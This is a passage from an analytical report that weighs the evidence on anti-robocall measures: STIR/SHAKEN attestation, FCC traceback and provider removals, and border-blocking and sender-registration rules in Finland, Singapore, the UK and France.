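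The gap also complicates comparisons between honeypots and ordinary phones. About 80% of the honeypots' calls arrived signed in 2024, compared with roughly half of the calls that TransNexus saw that October. The Observatory uses internet phone numbers, and a token is more likely to reach one of those than to reach a phone on an older network, so the difference doesn't show that robocallers sign more often than honest callers.

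#### Accident or evasion

TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarizes what 13 organizations and individuals told the FCC for its 2025 review. Eight raised the problem of non-internet links. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, two trade groups, added that these links distort competition, because the largest carriers can pass signatures to one another while smaller carriers cannot offer their customers the same protection.

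Some of the loss of call signatures may be deliberate. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, joined banking and consumer groups in telling the FCC that scammers' calls are routed over older links to strip out the signature and avoid blocking. TransNexus described the tactic as a way for signers to "launder" their identity. The fall in signed calls during 2025 fits this account, but companies choosing the cheapest routes could have produced the same fall. To tell the two apart, investigators would need routing records showing that a company used an older link when a cheaper internet link was available.

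In May 2026 the FCC proposed to forbid companies from intentionally choosing a link that loses a call's signature when they could use one that keeps it. It asked how anyone would prove intent, and whether dishonest companies would give up internet links altogether to avoid having a choice. A separate proposal from April 2025 would give companies with older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another way of passing on the signature, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. The 2025 proposal is easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a company has upgraded without establishing why it chose a route.

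### What an attestation level reveals

A call's attestation level gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that the company's software identified 1.6% of level A calls, 3.8% of level B calls and 7.8% of level C calls as robocalls. The level C rate was about five times the level A rate.

But level A calls are so common that they still include many of the robocalls. The table applies TransNexus' August rates to 100,000 arriving calls.

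| Level | Calls | Robocalls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33,800 | 541 | 33,259 |
| B | 5,700 | 217 | 5,483 |
| C | 8,000 | 624 | 7,376 |

Level A accounts for 39% of the robocalls in the table. A phone company that blocked every level C call would stop 624 robocalls but also 7,376 other calls, or about 12 for each robocall. Many of those other calls would be ordinary calls from abroad. The level is useful as one clue among several but is a poor rule for blocking calls.

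TransNexus also tracks the ten signing companies with the highest percentage of robocalls among their signed calls. These companies gave level A to 89.4% of the calls they signed in September 2025, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The share was 87.7% in January 2026 and 98.6% in July, then fell to 71% in August, when another 27% carried level C. TransNexus redoes the ranking each month, so these changes may reflect different companies on the list as much as changes in the companies' behavior. The ranking also uses percentages, so a small company can appear on it without sending many robocalls.

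A high share of level A calls does not prove that these companies sign falsely, because their customers may have real numbers. Better evidence of false signing comes from calls with numbers that the caller cannot have had a right to use:

- The American Bankers Association and other groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried level A or B.
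- TNS reported in mid-2026 that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls carried level A.
- For the first half of 2025, TNS told the FCC that certain large carriers had given level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, such as numbers not in use. Other carriers had done so for 57% of theirs.

TNS's mid-2026 figure for calls from invalid numbers was only about 1.6%. Signing may have improved, or TNS may have counted differently. Either way, the 2025 figures suggest that false signing extends beyond a few rogue companies.

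### Does STIR/SHAKEN work?

Whether the STIR/SHAKEN caller authentication system works depends partly on what it is for. When the FCC ordered phone companies to adopt it, the agency predicted that it would help law enforcement identify bad actors and help phone companies spot spoofed calls before they reached subscribers (Federal Register, 2020). A 2019 law requires the FCC to report to Congress every three years on how well the system works. The first report, in 2022, found the system effective at authenticating caller ID information, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. In a later order, the FCC (2024) restated the finding as "effective as designed" and said the benefits depend on providers applying the system properly.

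A system can meet that standard while the number of illegal calls stays the same. For the second report, the FCC (2025) asked for comments on the system's effectiveness "as a tool to combat illegal robocalls," which is a more demanding test. It also asked what standard to use to judge effectiveness, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025).

In the second report, completed in 2025, the FCC acknowledged the problem of improper attestations. It relied on that report in its May 2026 notice to defend the system, arguing that signatures deter spoofing, help investigators trace calls, and supply information to the software that blocks and labels calls. Supporters add that signatures were never meant to show a caller's intentions. *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025), from a group that represents internet-calling companies, calls the system "an important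 tool (among many)."

#### Tracing

There is fairly good evidence that caller authentication helps trace calls. In 2025 the originating provider had signed the call in 65% of the Industry Traceback Group's traces, according to TransNexus. In those cases, an investigator who started with the signer would have reached the originating provider immediately. The VON Coalition has proposed starting traces with the signer.

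Some of the other 35% of calls had misleading signatures, although the FCC's notice suggests that all of them were unsigned. In about 1,000 traces, a company further along the path had signed at level A or B, which only the originating provider may use. In some traces, the signer was not in the call's path at all. There seems to be no published estimate of how much time signatures save. Traces have become much faster, but that could also be due to the 24-hour deadline for replies.

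#### Labeling

The signer's name seems more useful than the attestation level for labeling calls. In August 2026, robocalls made up 7.8% of all level C calls but 69% of level C calls from the ten worst signers. A phone company that kept a record of each signer's past calls could treat calls from those ten with suspicion without treating most other level C calls the same way. ZipDX recommended this approach to the FCC and called it a powerful tool.

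Judging calls by their signer's reputation works less well against companies with no record. The Industry Traceback Group's traces in 2025 found an average of 30 or more new providers each month. A shell company can send many calls before it gets a bad reputation, unless phone companies limit how much traffic they accept from unfamiliar signers.

Phone companies also have to use signature data for it to improve call labeling. Numeracle told the FCC that analytics software often ignores this data. Numeracle has an interest in saying so because it sells a competing approach based on verified caller names. A phone company could check the claim cheaply by running its labeling software on the same calls with and without the signatures and comparing the mistakes. No company appears to have published such a test, so the benefit to labeling is plausible but unmeasured.

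#### Spoofing and intent

The system is mainly meant to deter spoofing, but the evidence on whether it does is indirect. The spread of level A robocalls from real numbers suggests that some callers now rent numbers they would once have faked. That is a modest success, because renting costs money and leaves a customer record. But the figures from TNS and the banking groups show that spoofed calls still get high attestation levels. Nobody seems to have measured the spoofed share of unwanted calls consistently from before the mandate until now, so it is impossible to say how much spoofing the system has prevented.

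A signature cannot show a caller's intent, as supporters point out, but about half of the unwanted calls to the Observatory in 2024 were signed at level A, which means the signer claimed to know its customer. Stricter rules on signing could help where that claim was false. In the other cases, a phone company knew who was making the calls and carried them anyway, and better signatures will not change that. Prasad and colleagues therefore recommend stronger customer and upstream checks, including limits on robocallers' access to legitimate numbers.

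## Tracing illegal calls and cutting off the providers that carry them

Traceback can identify a phone company that knowingly carries illegal calls, and the FCC can order other companies to refuse its traffic. Regulators and researchers report striking results from this approach, including a 99% fall in one kind of robocall, but most of these results lack a comparison that would show what caused them.

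### What the traces find

The latest full year of published traceback figures is 2024. These come from the Industry Traceback Group:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Phone companies identified | 699 | 714 |
| Companies new to the group | 270 | 275 |
| Companies that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces in which the caller got a warning or lost service | 84% | 69% |
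| Subpoenas and other legal demands to the group | 198 | 330 |

The 77 companies that repeatedly ignored requests equal about 11% of those identified, down from 13% the year before. This figure counts companies instead of requests and leaves out any company that ignored only one or two requests, so it is not a response rate in the usual sense.

The group's figures do not include the time each trace took. The law gives each company 24 hours to answer, and the average trace in 2024 had 4.9 hops, so a trace of that length would take about five days if every company used its full 24 hours. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company in the chain, according to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). Companies keep call records for different lengths of time, so a slow trace can reach a company after it has deleted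 them.

The fall from 84% to 69% is the most worrying change in the table, and the group does not explain it. Hijacked accounts may be part of the reason, since a provider that finds one may secure it rather than warn or drop the customer. The figure also combines warnings with terminations, although a warning alone does a fraudster no harm.

Few traces end in punishment. In 2024 the FCC worked with the Justice Department on eight robocall matters. It imposed one fine under the main robocall statute, $6 million against Steve Kramer, who arranged the calls that imitated President Biden. Neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any money under that statute that year. The FCC's list of fines referred to the Justice Department for collection goes back to 2018. If tracing reduces illegal calls, it must do so mainly by leading providers to drop callers and other companies to drop those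 providers.

### Project Point of No Entry

The Federal Trade Commission tried to cut off illegal calls where they entered the country. In Project Point of No Entry, it took 31 enforcement actions against gateway providers by sending letters that listed traced calls and linked to the recordings. Prasad and colleagues collected 1,353 of these recordings from December 2020 to October 2023 and searched for the same campaigns in their honeypot data.

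The campaigns targeted by the 31 letters accounted for 5.5% of the calls that the researchers had grouped into campaigns at the Robocall Observatory (19,735 of 360,723). Prasad and colleagues conclude that about 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped operating after the enforcement actions.

They do not show how they calculated the 99%. The closest figures they give are that former targets made up 8 of the 1,621 campaigns active at the Observatory in 2024 (0.49%) and 94 of the 15,084 at RRAPTOR, the commercial honeypot (0.62%). These are shares of all campaigns active in 2024, whereas the survival rate is the share of targets that were still active.

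Other figures in the study give two possible survival rates, depending on how campaigns are counted. The Observatory had recorded 1,925 campaigns that matched the letters. If the eight from 2024 are among them, only 0.4% survived, which fits the claim. But those 1,925 groups of recordings correspond to just 101 campaigns in the letters. If each of the eight belonged to a different one, about 8% survived. RRAPTOR also received 1,448 calls from targeted campaigns in under five months of 2024, or 1.4% of its grouped calls.

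#### Would the campaigns have ended anyway?

Prasad and colleagues report no comparison group, such as campaigns of similar age and size that no letter mentioned, so it is hard to tell how many of the targets would have stopped without a letter.

The study offers one clue to how long campaigns last. Many recordings give a number to call back, and these numbers stayed in use for an average of 88 days. Suppose that campaigns last *L* days on average and end at a constant rate. Then:

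share still running after *t* days = e^(−*t*/*L*)

If *L* is 88 days, about 98% of campaigns would have ended within a year without any letter, so a finding that 99% stopped would be almost no evidence that the letters worked. If *L* is two years, only 39% would have ended within the year without a letter, and the letters would account for most of the stops.

The longer figure is probably more accurate for these campaigns. A caller can change the callback number and keep the recording, so a campaign can last longer than any one number. The numbers' lifespans also varied widely, with 3,114 of the 6,010 lasting less than a day and 481 lasting more than a year. The targeted campaigns lasted unusually long. The Observatory first heard 96 of the 101 an average of 387 days before the first traced call in the letters. Campaigns that had already run for more than a year were unlikely to stop together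 by chance, so the letters probably had a substantial effect.

The same 387 days also measure how slow enforcement was, but they end at the first traced call, and the letter came even later.

Another difficulty is that the researchers tracked messages rather than the people behind them. They counted two transcripts as the same campaign only if the transcripts were at least 90% alike, so a group that switched to a new script would appear to have stopped, even if it called as many people as before.

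Prasad and colleagues say some campaigns survived because they used several providers. Targeted campaigns used an average of 1.62 providers, but one that threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes used ten, and one that impersonated Amazon used five. The explanation is plausible, because a campaign with ten providers can still use the other nine after one receives a letter. However, the researchers do not compare the number of providers used by campaigns that survived and campaigns that stopped.

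They could settle much of this with recordings they already have. For each letter, they could pick untargeted campaigns of the same age and size and count how many had stopped calling six months later. If 60% of those had stopped, compared with 99% of the targeted campaigns, the letters would account for the 39-point difference.

### Car warranties and student loans

In July 2022 the FCC acted against an operation that sold extended car warranties through prerecorded calls. Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones led the operation, which used a company called Sumco Panama. The FCC (2022) held the operation responsible for more than eight billion illegal calls since at least 2018. According to Consumer Reports, car-warranty calls had been the FCC's top source of complaints about unwanted calls in each of the previous two years.

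Traces had identified eight originating providers. On July 7 the FCC told them to stop carrying the calls, and its *Robocall Enforcement Notice to All U.S.-Based Voice Service Providers* (2022) allowed every other phone company in the country to block the traffic. RCR Wireless (2022) reported that none of the eight replied. Two weeks later the FCC ordered all US phone companies to act against the calls.

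In December 2022 the FCC announced that car-warranty calls had fallen by 99% since June. It took the figure from RoboKiller, which sells a call-blocking app. Outsiders cannot check how RoboKiller's software identified the calls, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

A general decline in robocalls does not explain the drop either. The call-blocking firm YouMail counted 50.4 billion robocalls in 2021 and expected 48.5 billion in 2022, according to Consumer Reports. One kind of call almost vanished while the total hardly changed, and this contrast is a rough substitute for the comparison group that the Point of No Entry study lacks. However, Ohio's attorney general sued Cox, Jones and others in the same month, so the operators may have stopped because of the lawsuit as well as the blocking.

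The FCC fined Sumco Panama and its associated companies almost $300 million in 2023, a year after the calls collapsed, so the fine could not have caused the drop. By September of that year, the agency had asked the Justice Department to collect the money.

It is less clear what replaced the calls. The total number of robocalls stayed nearly flat, which suggests that other robocalls replaced them, but YouMail also counts wanted calls such as pharmacy reminders, so we cannot tell from the total whether other scams grew. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the same callers switched to a different script.

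The FCC used the same method against calls about student-loan relief. In November 2022 it identified a company called Urth Access as a major source, and in December it ordered all US phone companies to stop carrying Urth Access's traffic. The agency later cited an 88% fall in student-loan robocalls from one month to the next.

This case is weaker evidence. The callers were exploiting interest in a federal plan to cancel student debt. In November 2022 courts blocked the plan and the government stopped taking applications, so the pitch would have lost much of its appeal that month even if the FCC had done nothing. The calls had also come back by April 2024, when the FCC warned DigitalIPvoice, a gateway provider, about several illegal student-loan robocalls that entered the country through its network.

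A warning was often enough to make a provider act. By January 2023 the FCC had warned more than 20 providers, and most had either cut off the traffic or said they would close down, according to Telecompetitor's *Two More Carriers Get FCC Robocall Cease and Desist Letters*. Closing complies with the warning, but the owners can then open another provider.

### Removing companies from the database

The FCC has two ways to disconnect a provider that ignores its warnings. It can notify the provider of suspected illegal calls, issue an initial order, and then issue a final order that requires the companies directly downstream to stop accepting the provider's calls after 30 days. It can also point out a defect in the provider's Robocall Mitigation Database filing, later give the provider a final 14 days to fix it, and remove the filing if the provider doesn't. Other companies then have two business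 days to stop accepting the provider's calls.

The FCC used the second method on a large scale for the first time in 2025:

| Date | Companies removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2025 | 185 | Defective filings |
| August 25, 2025 | 1,203 | Defective filings |
| September 30, 2025 | 13 | Defective filings |
| September 2, 2026 | 14 | Missing information |
| November 13, 2026 | 8 | Unanswered traceback requests |

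These five rounds total 1,423 companies, consistent with the total of more than 1,400 since January 2025 in Keith's (2026) *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*. The exact count for August 25 is from Roth Jackson's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers*.

The number of removals mostly reflects paperwork failures. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings, and the two August rounds removed those that had not. The FCC (2025) said that each of the first 185 had appeared in at least one trace as an originating, gateway or unresponsive provider, but it did not say this about the other 1,203. Some of them may have been carrying illegal calls, but others were probably dormant, or honest companies that had missed a deadline. The 14 companies removed in September 2026 had also failed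 to complete their filings, according to the FCC (2026).

Removing a dormant company from the register prevents anyone from buying the company later for its valid filing. It also makes the register a better guide for companies that check their upstream providers, although it does not stop any current calls.

No one appears to have published a measurement of illegal calls before and after the August removals. The two rounds of removals would suit such a study because the first group had links to traced calls and the second was much larger. Researchers could count the honeypot calls signed by each group in the weeks before and after its removal. If calls from the 185 providers stopped but the total stayed level, the traffic probably moved to other providers.

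### How long it takes to block a provider

The eight companies blocked in November 2026 were a better target, because all of them had ignored several traceback requests. The best documented is Advantage Investors, which first filed in the database in April 2023:

- **February 27, 2024.** The company received the first of at least eight traceback requests that it ignored within a week, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Advantage Investors llc* (2026).
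- **August 7, 2025.** State attorneys general warned the company. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025) had found at least 70 traces that year in which Advantage Investors accepted a suspicious call directly from a provider that would not answer.
- **September 29, 2025.** The FCC notified the company that its filing was defective, because it had promised to answer traceback requests and had not.
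- **August 27, 2026.** The FCC gave the company a final 14 days.
- **November 13, 2026.** The FCC removed it from the database.

The company stayed connected for 990 days after the first request it ignored. The FCC gave it 14 days to answer the first notice and 14 to answer the last, so its right to reply accounted for only 28 of the 410 days between the first notice and the removal. A shell company like the one in the earlier example, which cost $5,000 to set up and earned $1,000 a day, would make a profit of $985,000 in 990 days.

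The FCC removed Ananya Traders, one of the providers whose calls Advantage Investors accepted, from its Robocall Mitigation Database on September 30, 2025, according to TLP's *FCC Removes Ananya Traders LLC and Other Companies from RMD* (2025). Advantage Investors could keep accepting calls from other companies for more than a year.

The FCC has moved faster in other cases, but still left ample time for a mass-calling operation to make money. According to an FCC announcement, it notified Belthrough, which had carried calls that impersonated internet providers, in September 2025 and cut it off about six months later. SK Teleco, the provider consumer advocates had complained about, received its first notice in December 2025 and a second order in April 2026, and the FCC then had its calls blocked, according to Cord Cutters News' *The FCC Stops a Robocaller Who Pretended to Be Walmart*.

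Failing to answer a trace request is an easy violation to prove. The FCC only has to show that it was sent and that the provider did not answer, not that the call was illegal or that the provider knew about it. The FCC could therefore suspend a provider automatically after, say, three unanswered requests and restore it when it replied. An honest provider that had missed the emails could fix the problem in a day, but one that was hiding its customers would stay disconnected until it named them.

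### Old owners, new names

A company that the FCC has removed needs the consent of two FCC bureaus to file again. That condition applies to the company, so its owner might avoid it by registering another company.

The FCC has documented at least one group that did something similar. In October 2021 it told the provider PZ/Illum to stop carrying illegal robocalls. In February 2023 it issued a notice about One Eye LLC, which it described as an attempt by repeat offenders to evade enforcement. One Eye also ignored the FCC, and the agency ordered the companies directly downstream to block it, as reported in Cloud Communications Alliance's *FCC orders voice service providers to block or cease accepting traffic*. In May 2024, 31 months after its letter to PZ/Illum, the FCC named both companies as part of Royal Tiger, a group of people and businesses in the United States, Britain, the United Arab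 Emirates and India.

Cox had agreed not to engage in telemarketing, but traces still led to his operation in 2022, according to RCR Wireless.

Registration records can hint at common ownership. Three of the eight companies blocked in November 2026 (Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream) filed in the database on the same day in April 2024 and received consecutive file numbers. The FCC drew no conclusion from this. One owner could have registered all three, or three unrelated clients could have used the same filing agent.

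The rate of re-entry is hard to estimate. TransNexus reports that the Industry Traceback Group found about 23 providers a month in 2024 that it had not traced before, and 30 or more a month in 2025. Some of these must be honest start-ups, and others may be old companies that the group had no earlier reason to trace. TransNexus also reports that some database filings used the stolen identities of real companies, so even a complete list of declared owners would miss some returning offenders.

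The owners of a removed provider can start a new one cheaply. The FCC describes internet-calling providers that operate with a few staff, rented servers, online sign-ups and virtual offices. The FCC could measure how often owners return by comparing the owners, addresses, bank accounts and internet addresses of new applicants with those of the companies it has removed.

### Automated tracing

Prasad and colleagues argue that enforcement works but handles too few cases too slowly. Several members of the same team have designed a way to automate the tracing. Adei, Madathil and colleagues described it in *Jäger* (2024):

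1. Each participating phone company writes a short record of every call it handles. The record names the company that handed over the call, the company itself and the company that took the call next.
2. The company encrypts the record and sends it to a shared store. To open it, an investigator must know the two phone numbers and the time of the call, and must have a traceback authority's approval for that particular call.
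3. When someone like Joan reports a call, the investigator requests approval, retrieves the matching records and joins them into a path.

The last step takes a few seconds. The design also works if only some companies take part, because each record identifies the companies on either side. Nobody can browse the store to learn who calls whom or how much traffic one company sends to another, a figure phone companies regard as a trade secret. Outsiders cannot tell from the signature on a record which company signed it, but the authority can identify a company that files false records.

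The main obstacle is getting providers to participate. A provider that ignores traceback requests today would have no more reason to file honest records, so the FCC would probably have to make filing a condition of staying in the database. If the providers that exchange calls with it took part, their records would still expose it.

Automation would help most by reducing the effort each trace takes. The Industry Traceback Group completed about 14 traces a day in 2024 and had to choose which calls to trace. If tracing took almost no effort, investigators could trace every reported call, including single calls like the one to Joan, and work out which providers drew the most complaints per million calls carried. They could then spot a bad new provider within days.

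It would do much less to reduce delays at the FCC. The group sent Advantage Investors its first requests within about a week of the calls, but the company stayed connected for more than two and a half years after that.

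## Countries compared before and after new rules

American regulators changed many things at once, so it is hard to credit a fall in illegal calls to any one change. Some other countries brought in a single rule on a known date and published figures from before and after.

A useful comparison needs a dated change and a measure that stays the same throughout. It also needs a comparison group, such as a neighboring country or a type of fraud that the rule does not cover, to suggest what would have happened anyway. Let *A* be the amount of fraud the rule covers and *B* the amount in the comparison group, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

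effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

If covered scams fall by 500 a month and uncovered scams fall by 400, the comparison attributes a reduction of 100 a month to the rule. But if fraudsters respond by switching to uncovered scams, the comparison exaggerates the benefit because the switch raises the number of uncovered scams. Researchers therefore have to find out where the abuse went.

No country seems to have published all of this. Many regulators publish counts of blocked calls, which show that a filter is active but not how much fraud still gets through.

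| Country | Rule | Started |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Block foreign calls that show Finnish landline numbers | July 1, 2022 |
| Finland | Block foreign calls that show Finnish mobile numbers, unless the phone is abroad | October 2, 2023 |
| Singapore | Block spoofed Singapore numbers on foreign calls | December 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Block foreign calls that display UK landline numbers | January 2025 |
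| Singapore | Register the names that organizations show on texts | March 2022, compulsory from January 31, 2023 |
| Philippines | Register every SIM card | December 2022 |
| Mexico | Register every mobile line | 2009, repealed by 2012 |
| France | Authenticate calling numbers | October 2024 |

### Finland's border block

Finnish phone companies used to have almost no way to identify callers from abroad or check their right to the numbers they used, according to Traficom, the communications regulator. Traficom's working group proposed banning Finnish numbers on calls from abroad. Any such call would then count as spoofed, and companies could block it without knowing anything about the caller.

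Filtering calls from landline numbers is simple because landlines stay in one place. Mobile numbers need an exception for people who are travelling, such as a Finn on holiday in Spain. The company that receives the call checks with a shared service whether the mobile subscription is currently abroad, and lets the call through if it is. Traficom (2024) explains that every company had to install the filter, because criminals would have used any company without it.

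| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to technical-support calls | €7.1 million in 2020 and 2021 together | Under €600 in the second half of 2022 |
| False numbers among calls from abroad | About 75% in July 2021 | About 10%, later 3% |
| Blocked calls showing Finnish mobile numbers | Over 200,000 a day at the peak, October 2023 | About 500,000 a month by March 2024 |

Finland's National Bureau of Investigation supplied the figure for earlier losses, and phone companies counted the calls. The drop in blocked calls suggests that many callers gave up once their calls stopped getting through.

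The fall in losses is the most impressive result here, but its timing does not quite match the rule's. Elisa and Traficom's *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*, an application for a European crime-prevention award, puts criminals' proceeds in 2022 at under €3,000. If that figure covers the whole year, losses had already collapsed in the first half, before the rule took effect. Elisa, Finland's leading phone company, had begun blocking these calls in 2021, but it has only about 40% of the market. Other companies may also have started early, or the callers may have given up on Finland once so many of their calls failed. An unrelated event, such as the closure of a call center, could also have ended the calls.

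If police reports recorded each victim's phone company, researchers could use Elisa's head start to find out, by comparing its customers with those of other companies between late 2021 and July 2022.

NCSC-FI's *Weekly review* (2025), from Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, compares later shares of false numbers, 10% and 3%, with a starting point of "as many as 90%." But the award application gives 90% for peak days and 75% for July 2021 as a whole. The improvement is large even from the lower starting point. At 75%, there are three false calls for every genuine one, and at 3% there is one for every 32 genuine calls. If the number of genuine calls stayed the same, false calls fell by about 99%.

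Elisa and Traficom estimate that the block has cut criminals' proceeds by tens of millions of euros. If losses to technical-support scam calls had continued at the 2020–21 rate of about €3.6 million a year, stopping them would have saved around €12 million by late 2025, so they must have assumed that the problem would have grown or that the block also prevented other scams. They evaluated their own project, and Elisa sells the technology abroad.

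#### Where Finnish fraud went

Traficom's *Obligations of the Regulation come into effect* (2023) warned that criminals could still hide their numbers or call from foreign ones. These include numbers beginning with +29, which resemble the 0295 series that Finnish authorities use. In the summer of 2025, NCSC-FI received more and more reports of callers posing as banks or officials, often from foreign numbers and rarely from Finnish ones. The bank OP has warned of similar calls in fluent Finnish from both foreign and Finnish numbers.

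Total fraud in Finland kept growing. Attempted fraud rose from €76.9 million in 2023 to €107.2 million in 2024, according to *Volume of fraud skyrockets in Finland*, published by Finance Finland, the financial industry's trade association. Finance Finland's *Total value of attempted digital fraud climbed to €148 million* gives the total for 2025 as €148 million and reports that victims' actual losses rose from €62.9 million in 2024 to €72.5 million in 2025.

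Much of this fraud never involved a spoofed number, but one category, the "safe account" scam, usually begins with a phone call. The caller poses as a bank employee and persuades the victim to move money to an account the criminal controls. These scams involved €38.4 million in 2025, of which banks blocked or recovered €23.8 million. The remaining €14.6 million is about four times the yearly average that Finns lost to technical-support calls before the block. The comparison probably overstates the growth, because banks usually record more fraud than the police. Banks also counted safe-account scams as phishing until 2025, so nobody knows how common they were before the rule.

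Some of these callers may have switched from technical-support scams, but a weaker language barrier is another likely cause. Small languages used to protect people from foreign fraudsters. *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, from Estonia's information-system authority (RIA), attributes a tripling of Estonian losses in 2025 to the collapse of that barrier. The barrier would have weakened in Finland too, whatever its phone companies did.

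Estonia may not be a good comparison group for Finland, where losses rose by only 15% in 2025. Finland lost more per person than Estonia in 2024 (about €11 against €7) but less in 2025 (€13 against €21), so the ranking depends on the year. Both countries' totals also include fraud that has nothing to do with phones.

### Singapore's border block

IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator, has one of the clearest counts of how a border block affects calls. About 700 million calls from abroad showed a Singapore number in the first nine months of 2022. That fell to 18 million in the same months of 2023, after the block began. Phone companies judged 12 million of those to be spoofed and stopped them.

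The 97% drop is more informative than a count of blocked calls because it covers every call that reached the border, blocked or not. It shows that callers largely stopped using Singapore numbers, though they may have kept calling. Phone companies blocked more than 300 million foreign calls of all kinds in those nine months of 2023, twice as many as a year earlier. Only 12 million of them used spoofed Singapore numbers, so at least 288 million were other kinds of call, compared with at most about 150 million in the same months of 2022.

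That increase of at least 138 million equals about a fifth of the drop in calls showing Singapore numbers. Better filters, callers switching to foreign numbers, or both could explain it. IMDA could separate the two effects by running its 2022 filters on a sample of the 2023 traffic.

### The United Kingdom's unfinished block

British phone companies already had to block some spoofed calls from abroad when Ofcom, the communications regulator, extended its guidance to cover the landline number shown on the recipient's screen. Ofcom's *Clamping down on scam calls from abroad* reports that BT stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month after it voluntarily began blocking calls on this basis.

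Ofcom also has a better measure than blocked calls. Since 2021 it has asked adults whether they received a suspicious call in the past three months, and it kept this question when it dropped others from the survey in 2025. Among landline users, 56% said yes in 2021, 48% in early 2024 and 39% in February 2026. Among mobile users, the share fell over the same period from 45% to 39% and then to 32%.

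The fall began well before January 2025. For landline users, it averaged about 3.3 percentage points a year up to early 2024 and 4.5 points a year afterward. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, because the first two surveys each covered only about 2,100 people.

Texts provide a rough comparison group because the border rule does not apply to them. The share of mobile users who received a suspicious text fell from 74% in 2021 to 56% in 2024, a drop of about a quarter. Suspicious calls to landlines fell by only about a seventh over the same period. Something other than border blocking was evidently reducing unwanted contact, perhaps text filters or fraudsters' move to messaging apps.

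Financial losses are harder to compare. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) cites losses of £107 million in 2023 and about £160 million in 2025 from scams in which phone calls or texts led people to send money themselves. The earlier figure came from 14 large banks and the later one from a trade body with about 300 members, so losses may not have risen.

#### The gap for mobile numbers

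The British guidance exempted mobile numbers so that people could still ring home from abroad. In early 2026 Ofcom asked the mobile networks how many calls from abroad arrived with UK mobile numbers. The networks reported about six times as many as they knew to be genuine, with individual estimates ranging from four to thirteen times. Ofcom concluded that at least some criminals had "very likely" moved from spoofing landlines to mobiles.

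That is plausible, and phone companies reported the same shift, but there is no earlier figure to compare with the new count. Some of the unexplained calls are also legitimate. For example, a self-employed plumber may use a virtual mobile number that runs through a data center abroad. BT told Ofcom that there is no definitive evidence on the scale of mobile spoofing.

From July 15, 2027, British phone companies must hide the mobile number from the recipient of any call from abroad that they cannot verify. German companies have had to do something similar with most German numbers since December 2022. Ofcom decided against blocking the calls outright because that could cut off genuine travelers on older networks. It also rejected Finnish-style roaming checks as too costly and complex for a problem that newer networks will gradually reduce. The consumer group Which? objected that Ofcom had given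 no estimate of the cost of blocking.

Hiding the number will probably help less than blocking the call. In Ofcom's 2026 survey, 24% of people said they would be likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar UK mobile number, 17% from a withheld number and 8% from an unfamiliar foreign number. If people behave as they say, a fraudster whose UK mobile number is withheld will still reach about 70% as many people as before. The 2027 start date gives Ofcom time to collect monthly counts before the rule begins. Ofcom should also count calls from withheld and foreign numbers, because fraudsters are most likely to switch to those.

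### Call authentication in France

France applies authentication more strictly than the United States does. Since October 2024, French phone companies have had to cut off calls whose numbers fail authentication, whereas American companies can deliver them. Calls from French mobiles abroad were a weak point, as in Britain. Since January 2026, companies have hidden French mobile numbers on calls from abroad that they cannot authenticate.

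Complaints to the French regulator, Arcep, about spoofed numbers rose after the system started. News about the rule may have prompted more people to complain, so the rise does not show that the system failed. France's experience cannot yet show whether cutting off unauthenticated calls works better than labeling them, because there is no consistent count of spoofed calls.

### Registers of names on text messages

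A text can show the sender's name instead of a phone number. Before Singapore had a register, a fraudster could send a text under a bank's name, and the recipient's phone might display it in the same thread as the bank's real messages. In March 2022 Singapore let organizations reserve their names, and phone companies blocked texts from anyone else who used them. Registration became compulsory on January 31, 2023 for every organization that sends texts under a name. According to IMDA's *Anti Scam Measures*, texts from unregistered senders were then labeled "Likely-SCAM."

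Singapore's register of text-message sender names applies a customer check to businesses. Its operator has to establish who is entitled to a name such as "DBS," but does not need to identify the recipients or judge whether the messages are honest. Nearly 4,000 merchants had registered by December 2023, up from 198 in October 2022, according to IMDA. Honest senders had a strong reason to register, because their customers would otherwise see a scam warning.

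Both stages preceded large falls in reported scams:

- In the voluntary stage, text-message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, as Mobile World Live reported from IMDA's figures. Just over 120 organizations had joined by August 2022, according to IMDA (2022).
- In the compulsory stage, cases fell by 70% within three months.

The voluntary result is measured from an unusually bad period. In December 2021, fraudsters posing as the bank OCBC in text messages began stealing from its customers, eventually taking about S$13.7 million, and IMDA sped up the register because of the surge in such scams. Cases would probably have fallen from that peak anyway. The second fall is stronger evidence, because the rule changed for every sender on one day. But three months is a short time, and phone companies had also started scanning texts for scams in 2022.

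Fraudsters could still send texts from ordinary numbers, use a messaging app or call. Police figures for all scams show no early benefit. *Singapore records first-ever decline in scam cases* (VietnamPlus, 2026) reports that cases fell for the first time in 2025, from 51,501 to 37,308. The fall came two years after both the register and the border block, so neither is an obvious explanation. *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that scams by people posing as government officials, which often involve a phone call, rose by 123.6% in the same year.

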